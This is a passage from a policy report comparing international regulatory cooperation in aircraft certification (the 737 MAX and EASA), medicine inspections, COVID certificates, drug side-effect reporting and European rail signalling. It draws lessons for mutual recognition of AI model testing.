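The authority in a manufacturer's home country takes the lead in approving a new airliner. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for Boeing, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it for Airbus. When Boeing wants to sell an aircraft in Europe, EASA "validates" the American approval by looking closely at features that are new, unusual or critical and relying on the FAA for the rest. An agreement in force since May 2011 governs this process in both directions.

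The arrangement relied on similar design rules and long experience of working together, and EASA gradually became less involved in American projects. It validated the 737 MAX during this period. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The original version of MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. False readings from this sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots lost control of both aircraft, and 346 people died.

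EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that when the agency validated the aircraft, nobody had adequately pointed out to it that MCAS was a new or critical function. EASA has a reason to blame others, since it is describing its own failure, but American investigators found that Boeing had not fully informed the FAA either after making MCAS more powerful late in the design. The mistake therefore passed from Boeing to the FAA, and from the FAA to EASA.

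A second authority is supposed to catch what the first one misses, and it does this best when it works independently, as with tests of AI models. If it examines only what the first has flagged, it will also miss every feature the first failed to flag, so the second check will add paperwork but very little safety.

After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and EASA did so on 12 March, a day before the United States. EASA then reviewed the whole flight control system itself, assigning around 20 experts for around 20 months, or about 33 person-years. Besides the problems with MCAS, the review found that a fault in a single bundle of wires could have caused the same kind of nose-down movement. The original certification should have removed this risk, and Boeing had to separate the wiring. The time EASA spent gives an idea of how much work recognition normally saves, although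 a review after two crashes goes much deeper than an ordinary validation.

In January 2021, EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agency had "stopped this trend" of relying more on the FAA and would make its own safety assessments of critical systems. AIN's *EASA To Strengthen Safety Reviews of U.S.-certified Aircraft* (2021) reports that the change also applied to aircraft from Canada and Brazil. China assessed the MAX separately, and Ky did not know when it would finish. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023, almost two years after Europe approved the aircraft.

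The agreement survived. AIN's *Dickson* (2021) reports that the FAA's head told American lawmakers his agency would watch whether EASA's extra scrutiny stayed within the agreement's terms. Under the current procedures, EASA publishes a list of subjects that concern it, such as the use of multicore processors. If an American project involves certain items on the list, EASA classifies it as "non-Basic" and examines it more closely. This lets EASA decide where to look, at least for dangers it has already thought of. MCAS might still have escaped this closer examination if nobody had connected it with an item on the list.

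Closer scrutiny has changed aircraft as well as procedures. FlightGlobal reports that Boeing has to develop a more reliable way of handling the sensor data for the 737-10, a larger version of the MAX. The scrutiny has also taken time and effort, as Ky said it would. Even the head of Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, had worried that the two authorities would diverge, since Airbus needs American approval and Boeing needs European approval. By the end of Ky's term the relationship had improved, and Flottau and Broderick report in *Ky* that EASA, the FAA and Boeing had agreed on a plan for certifying the 777X.

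The MAX also shows why mistakes in aviation get corrected. News of an airliner crash spreads worldwide within hours, and international rules call for an investigation and a public report, as happened after Überlingen. The ROCA flaw, by contrast, was in certified products for years without any sign that something was wrong.

### Inspections of medicine factories

Factories that sold medicines in both the EU and the United States used to be inspected by both. The inspectors checked much the same things, such as whether the factory was clean, whether it tested its ingredients, and whether its records matched what it had made. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to accept each other's inspections, but that part of their agreement never fully took effect. They tried again in 2014, after a 2012 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearer authority to rely on foreign inspectors.

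Preparation took five years. European inspectorates already audited one another, and FDA staff observed these audits and read each country's laws, conflict-of-interest rules and a sample of its inspection reports. The EU had only one American agency to assess and finished in June 2017, while the FDA had to judge every member state separately. Recognition began that November with the eight countries that were ready, so they did not have to wait for the slowest inspectorate. The FDA accepted the twenty-eighth, Slovakia, in July 2019.

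The two sides also had to deal with trade secrets. In August 2017 they signed a confidentiality commitment that allowed the FDA to send European authorities complete inspection reports, including commercial information that it could not publish. A European inspector who doubts an American colleague's conclusion can therefore read the full report without it being made public.

The agreement covers most medicines for people and, since 2023, some for animals. It excludes human blood, tissues and organs, and it left human vaccines and plasma-derived medicines for a later decision. Each side may also use the other's reports on factories in other countries, such as India, but does not have to.

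The number of inspections avoided is hard to measure. A German report on a factory in Hamburg saves the FDA a trip only if the FDA would otherwise have gone there, and part of the purpose was to send inspectors to riskier sites. Suppose the FDA had planned 200 visits to European factories in a year and could replace 180 of them with European reports. If it used the time for 180 visits to factories in Asia, its total number of inspections would stay the same, but more factories would be inspected. The reduction in laboratory tests is easier to see. European importers used to retest every batch of medicine from the United States, but since July 2019 they have been able to rely on the American manufacturer's tests.

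There is no well-known case in which patients were harmed because one side trusted the other's inspection of a factory in its own territory. The closest comparison involves a Chinese manufacturer of valsartan, a common drug for high blood pressure. In 2018, regulators learned that its valsartan contained a probable carcinogen, which came from a chemical process the company had adopted years earlier. Routine tests did not check for this impurity. American inspectors had visited in 2017 and criticised how the company dealt with unexplained test results, but the FDA sent a formal warning only after the contamination was known. If European officials had received the American report in 2017, they would have had a clue but no reason to recall the drug, because none of the inspectors knew about the impurity.

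### How AI model testing compares

| What helped recognition | Evidence from the three schemes | AI model testing today |
|---|---|---|
| Stable test methods | Rules for medicine factories change slowly; a Common Criteria certificate goes out of date with the next version | Not met; models and tests both change within months |
| Visible failures | Crashes exposed MCAS within five months; EUCLEAK stayed hidden for 14 years | Partly met; some incidents become public, but often only the developer has the logs |
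| Comparable regulators | The FDA assessed each European inspectorate separately, and observed audits, before accepting it | Met by a few institutes at most; the joint tests have given them some practice |
| Low secrecy between authorities | The EU and the FDA exchange full inspection reports; security laboratories' reports stay confidential | Mostly not met; developers and institutes often withhold the most important evidence |

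A Common Criteria evaluator can test each encryption method on a permitted list, but an AI model's behaviour cannot be listed in advance, and Patel notes that it is unclear what a security requirement for such a component should contain. If countries generally accepted each other's verdicts that a model is safe, they would therefore repeat the mistake the Common Criteria members made before 2014, when they accepted judgements they could not compare. From 2014, the members limited recognition to simple evaluations and those that followed a shared profile. AI institutes could begin in the same way, with a few tests whose every step they have agreed on and results that expire when the developer changes the model.

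## Common formats and common rules: health certificates, drug-safety reports and railways

Mutual recognition requires a country to trust a foreign authority's judgement. Countries can instead agree only on a format for exchanging facts and draw their own conclusions, or they can go further than recognition and adopt one common rule. The EU created a common format with its COVID certificate and has spent more than thirty years trying to adopt a common rule for railway signalling. The international form for reporting drug side effects is also a common format, but it spread far more slowly than the certificate.

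### A certificate from Athens, checked in Copenhagen

In early 2021, European governments were planning to exempt vaccinated travellers from tests and quarantine, but a border officer in Copenhagen could not tell whether a Greek vaccination card was genuine. The European Commission proposed a common certificate on 17 March. *Reviewfacility.eu*, by NLnet, a Dutch foundation that helped run security reviews of the system, describes the certificate as signed data in a QR code, with a gateway that distributes the keys for checking it.

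Suppose Eleni gets her second dose in Athens and flies to Copenhagen ten days later. The Greek health service writes a short record with her name, date of birth, the vaccine, the number of doses and the date. It uses codes from shared lists, so EU/1/20/1528 means the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in every country. It then signs the record with a secret key, using the same method as C2PA metadata, and puts the record and signature into a QR code that Eleni can carry on her phone or on paper.

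Greece sends the matching public key to the gateway. The gateway checks that the key comes from the Greek authority and makes it available to the other countries, whose scanning apps store it. When an officer in Copenhagen scans Eleni's code, the app uses the Greek key to check that Greece signed exactly this record. The app does not contact Greece, so it works offline and Greek officials don't learn where she went.

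The officer then applies Denmark's own entry rules. If Denmark requires a test from anyone whose last dose was less than 14 days ago, Eleni needs one even though her certificate is valid. A country with no waiting period would exempt her.

This freedom had limits, because the regulation covered the acceptance of certificates as well as their format, according to EU Monitor, a site that tracks EU legislation. A country that waived travel restrictions for vaccinated people had to accept other members' certificates on the same terms, at least for vaccines the EU had approved. National limits on how long a vaccination counted had also begun to diverge, so from February 2022 the EU made a first course valid for travel for a standard 270 days. The format had solved the problem of forged cards, but travellers still needed a small common rule to know whether they could cross several borders.

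### From proposal to worldwide use

The gateway opened on 1 June 2021, 76 days after the Commission's proposal, and the regulation applied from 1 July. National health authorities had already begun work on the technical standards, and the contractors, T-Systems and SAP, reused much of the architecture of the tracing-app gateway they had built earlier.

Countries had issued more than 1.7 billion certificates by the end of March 2022, according to GTP's *EU Says Covid Certificate Facilitated Travel More Than Other Tools* (2023). Far fewer people held one, because each new dose or test could produce another certificate. Nearly 80 countries and territories had connected by the time the EU's law expired on 30 June 2023.

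The World Health Organization (WHO) commissioned T-Systems to build a similar gateway in February 2022, according to *Calling out Covid*, an account by Höttges, the head of T-Systems' parent company. In mid-2023 the WHO adopted the EU's system as the basis of a global network for health certificates, which it hopes to use for other vaccinations too.

The European Court of Auditors judged the EU Digital COVID Certificate effective in making travel easier (*Facilitating travel during the pandemic*, 2023). That finding does not show that the certificate slowed the epidemic. Once Omicron was spreading, a vaccinated traveller with a valid certificate could easily be infectious.

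### Why the certificate had an easier task than the tracing apps

The certificate was useful to Eleni even if nobody else on her flight had one, whereas a tracing warning required both people to have an app when they met. She also had a strong reason to get a certificate because it could spare her a test or a quarantine, but a tracing app mostly protected other people.

The data were simpler too. One public key could verify millions of certificates, and countries could exchange it weeks before anyone travelled, whereas a patient's tracing keys had to arrive within days to be useful. No health records passed through the certificate gateway, so France did not have to settle its argument with other countries about who should hold data on people's contacts. The French app could display the certificates even though it could not exchange tracing data.

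A common format was enough mainly because countries could respond differently to the same certificate without defeating its purpose. Denmark and Sweden might disagree about whether ten days was long enough after a dose, but they would agree on when Eleni had her dose. The risk level on a tracing key, however, was already a judgement, and it meant little to a country that did not know how the sender had reached it.

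Countries still had to trust foreign issuers, because a signature shows who signed a record, not whether the record is true. In October 2021, certificates with valid signatures in the name of Adolf Hitler circulated online, apparently because people had gained access to national issuing systems. NLnet's reviewers found no major vulnerability that an outsider could exploit, but one reference version of the software did too little to check the data countries uploaded, which was harmless only as long as every country behaved honestly. The auditors later asked for countries to communicate better about such incidents, according to European Sources Online's *Tools facilitating travel within the EU during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

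### One form for drug side effects

Regulators need foreign reports of side effects because rare ones seldom appear in clinical trials. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 50,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 people includes even one case is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 6 per cent.

After approval, a country with 100,000 users would have about two cases, which its doctors might attribute to chance. Twenty such countries would have about forty cases in total, and someone who saw all forty reports would probably investigate.

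The format for these reports is E2B, a standard from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which drug regulators and manufacturers from Europe, Japan and the United States founded in 1990. Suppose a woman in Osaka takes a new arthritis drug and develops a rash and then liver failure. Her report would contain these groups of fields:

| Part of the report | What it records | The Osaka case |
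|---|---|---|
| Case | A worldwide identifier, dates and any linked reports | The number the first sender gave it |
| Reporter | Profession and country | A hospital doctor in Japan |
| Patient | Age, sex, weight and medical history | A woman of 61 with no earlier liver disease |
| Reactions | Each reaction, its dates, seriousness and outcome | Rash, recovered; liver failure, not recovered |
| Drugs | Each drug, its dose and dates, and whether the reporter suspects it | The arthritis drug, suspected; a blood-pressure pill, not suspected |
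| Assessment | Test results, a written account and an opinion on the cause | Rising liver enzymes from the third week |

A shared dictionary called MedDRA keeps the medical terms consistent. It has more than 80,000 entries, each with a numeric code, and groups those that mean the same thing. A report of a "heart attack" and one of a "myocardial infarction" therefore count together, whatever language the doctors used. Coders still choose which entry fits, so one may enter "liver failure" where another enters only "abnormal liver test".

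ICH agreed on the first version of E2B in 1997 and completed the current one, R3, in 2012. Japan began accepting R3 in 2016, and the EU made it compulsory in June 2022. The FDA began accepting it on a voluntary basis in January 2024, according to *FDA sets October deadline for new safety reporting format*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for people who work with regulators. An FDA notice made R3 compulsory for reports on marketed drugs from 1 October 2026, fourteen years after ICH finished it.

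During those years some regulators used R3 while others used the older R2, and the two differed enough that ICH had to write a compatibility guide, RAPS reports. For example, R2 records seriousness for the whole case, while R3 records it for each reaction. If a company converts the Osaka report from R2 to R3, the R2 seriousness field shows that something serious happened, but not whether it was the rash or the liver failure.

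National differences remain within R3. Companies that report to the FDA must fill in its regional fields as well as the common ones, as *FDA´s Implementation Guide for ICH E2B (R3)* explains. ICH's companion guideline on definitions also refers companies to local regulators where requirements vary, as *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on Safety Data Management reaches Step 4* notes. Drug laws determine who has to report, since E2B, like the OECD's form for AI incidents, does not. In both the EU and the United States, a manufacturer generally has 15 days to report a serious side effect that its labelling does not mention.

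### Duplicate reports

A common format makes reports easier to exchange, which also makes it easier to count the same case more than once. The doctor in Osaka might tell both the manufacturer and the Japanese regulator, and the patient's daughter might also write to the manufacturer. If the doctor later describes the case in a journal, every company that sells one of the drugs involved may report it again.

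E2B's worldwide identifier solves part of this problem. Anyone who forwards a report is supposed to keep the original number, so a database can recognise the copy. But when two people report the same case independently, each report gets its own number, and the same patient can be counted twice unless someone spots the match in the details. If four reports of liver failure would be expected by chance and there are five real cases, three duplicates would raise the count to eight, twice the expected number.

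In 2005, Niklas Norén, Roland Orre and Andrew Bate tested software for finding such duplicates in the WHO's database of side effects. It detected 63 per cent of the known duplicates, and 71 per cent of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates. The test predates R3 and methods have improved since, so these figures don't reflect today's error rate. But duplicates are still hard to detect for the reason the researchers gave. Reports arrive without names, which protects patients but makes it harder to tell when two reports describe the same patient.

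### Thirty signalling systems

A driver who misses a red signal can cause a collision, so most main lines have equipment that monitors the train's speed and applies the brakes automatically. Each country developed its own system. IRG-Rail's *Network access challenges following the deployment of ERTMS* (2024), a paper by European rail regulators, explains that a single manufacturer often built the system for a single national railway. About 30 of these systems remain in use. Even two countries with the same system may have incompatible versions.

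A train that crosses borders therefore has to either carry several systems, each with its own software, certification and driver training, or change locomotives at the border. Eurostar's high-speed trains need six to eight systems, according to EIM's *The Economic Burden of Non-Standardisation of ERTMS in European Railways* (2026), a paper by the organisations that manage the tracks. This arrangement is expensive but mostly safe, because a train without the right equipment is not normally allowed to run.

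The European Train Control System (ETCS) is meant to replace the national systems. Devices between the rails, called balises, send a passing train its position, the speed limits ahead and the gradient. In the more advanced version, a control centre also radios the train how far it may go. An onboard computer calculates the highest safe speed, shows it to the driver and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it.

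The braking distance shows why the computer needs this information early. A train that travels at speed v and slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop. At 300 km/h (83 metres per second), with a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, that is about 7 kilometres, much further than a driver can see.

For railways, countries had to agree on how trains respond to a message as well as on its format. If a trackside signal orders a train to stop within 7 kilometres, every train has to be able to read the message and start braking in time. Engineers can build a module that lets an ETCS train read one older national system, but a train that visits five countries with old systems needs five modules, which keeps most of the expense that ETCS was supposed to remove.

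### How national variants came back

The rail industry and the European Commission began studying incompatible national signalling systems in 1989. The first EU law came in 1996, and binding technical specifications followed in 2002. Yet *A single European rail traffic management system* (European Court of Auditors, 2017) found that no train in the EU had a European Train Control System (ETCS) unit that could work on every stretch of track equipped with ETCS.

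One cause was that the standard changed every two years on average, while railway equipment lasts about thirty. Countries that installed it early got versions that were incompatible with later trains or tracks. In 2017, Spain still had to upgrade more than half of its 1,902 kilometres of ETCS line.

The other cause was national habit. According to EIM, track managers wrote their own operating rules into their orders, manufacturers adapted their products to each order, and safety authorities added further requirements before approving the result. Some of this was justified, because networks differ in their layout and in how staff maintain them. But it led to more than 150 country-specific variants of the one system that had nominally replaced about 30 incompatible ones, according to a study for the Commission cited in *Co-operation is key to rapid deployment* (Jackson, 2026).

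Equipment with a certificate of compliance can therefore still fail to work with a particular track. EU law deals with this through extra compatibility checks. Global Railway Review reports that sixteen countries run these checks, each on its own terms. The checks began as a temporary measure. The *Position Paper on ETCS System Compatibility Checks (ESC)* (2026), by the railway-company associations AERRL, ERFA, CER and EIM, says that they vary from minimal to extensive and have become barriers to entering a market. The associations want a shared register of completed tests and a duty to reuse the results. This would amount to mutual recognition, which the common system was supposed to make unnecessary. The associations accept that the checks find real faults and that abolishing the checks at once would be unrealistic.

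Fitting ETCS to an existing vehicle cost about €450,000 in 2018 and €900,000 in 2022. The Commission's study partly blamed weak competition among suppliers. The suppliers replied that at least seven companies make the equipment and that customers' special requirements add the most to the cost. EIM, whose members buy the trackside equipment, says track managers, suppliers and safety authorities share the blame for the fragmentation. Each group has money at stake, but all name national requirements as a cause.

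### Track and trains against the target

The law requires ETCS on the whole core network, the EU's 62,960 kilometres of most important lines, by the end of 2030. At the end of 2024 it was working on 10,600 kilometres, or 17 per cent, and governments' own plans reach only 51 per cent by the deadline, according to Railway PRO's *Trackside ERTMS deployment*. Meeting the target would take

(62,960 − 10,600) / 6 ≈ 8,700 km a year.

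The auditors counted about 4,100 kilometres equipped with ERTMS on the main corridors in late 2016, and the pace since then has been roughly 800 kilometres a year. Speaking for Europe's railway companies in *ERTMS Status and Outlook*, Mazzola (2026) called the 2030 deadline unachievable.

Trains are behind as well. ERA's *Third ERTMS Work Plan* (2026), a summary by the EU's railway agency, reports that about 19 per cent of the fleet had ETCS at the end of 2024. So did about 10 per cent of the track on the wider network, which has until 2050 to install it. Both the train and the track need ETCS for it to work, much as a tracing warning depended on two phones. If trains were assigned to lines at random, only 0.19 × 0.10, or about 2 per cent, of running would use ETCS. The real share should be higher because companies put equipped trains on equipped lines, but by 2017 Poland had bought ETCS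 trains that could use the system on just 218 kilometres.

The companies that pay for ETCS often gain little from it. Germany's older systems work well, and only 10 to 15 per cent of its trains are international. EU law has generally required new vehicles to have ETCS since 2015, but according to IRG-Rail, about 54 per cent of those that entered service between 2015 and 2019 did not have it. When countries were set to miss the targets of a 2009 plan, the Commission negotiated later dates instead of taking them to court.

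### What the three systems required

| | COVID certificate | Drug-safety reports (E2B) | Rail signalling (ETCS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What countries had to agree on | The fields, the signature method and whose keys to trust | The fields and a medical vocabulary | How track and train communicate, and how the train responds |
| Who could compel them | The EU, for its members; other countries chose to join | Each regulator, for companies in its own market | The EU, but it did not enforce its early deadlines |
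| Time taken | 106 days from the proposal to the law's application | 14 years from the current version to the US requirement | 35 years from the first study to a tenth of the wider network |
| National freedom that remained | Entry rules, within EU limits | What companies must report, extra fields, and whether to restrict a drug | Little in law; more than 150 variants in practice |

A format is easier to agree on than a common rule, but adopting one can still be slow. E2B requires far less of governments than ETCS does, yet its current version took fourteen years to become compulsory in the United States. Drug companies and regulators already had databases that worked with the older version, just as railways already had working signals. The certificate had almost nothing to replace, and governments wanted it before the summer holidays. ETCS has also been easier to install outside Europe,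 where a single company often builds a new line with no older system on it.

Legal power made less difference than one might expect. A federal law that preempted state AI laws could displace them on the day it took effect, but EU law could not displace railway signals that quickly, because they were bolted to the track and still prevented collisions. Until recently, EU law set no date for removing them. The current deadlines run from 2040 to 2050, and a line's owner may have to maintain both the old and new systems until the old one is gone.

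Common rules are also harder to improve than common formats. When ICH changed its form, regulators could accept both versions for years and lose only some detail, but a change to the ETCS specification may mean refitting locomotives. In 2024 IRG-Rail reported that most of the rail leasing companies it had met wanted a freeze on upgrades for at least ten years. At a conference in April 2026, the head of the EU's railway agency asked whether the specifications should change less often. Jackson reports that the head of the EU's rail research partnership cautioned there that "stability does not mean stagnation" and said the present system was not sustainable. A long freeze would protect the companies that invested early, but it would also leave the standard's faults in place for another decade.
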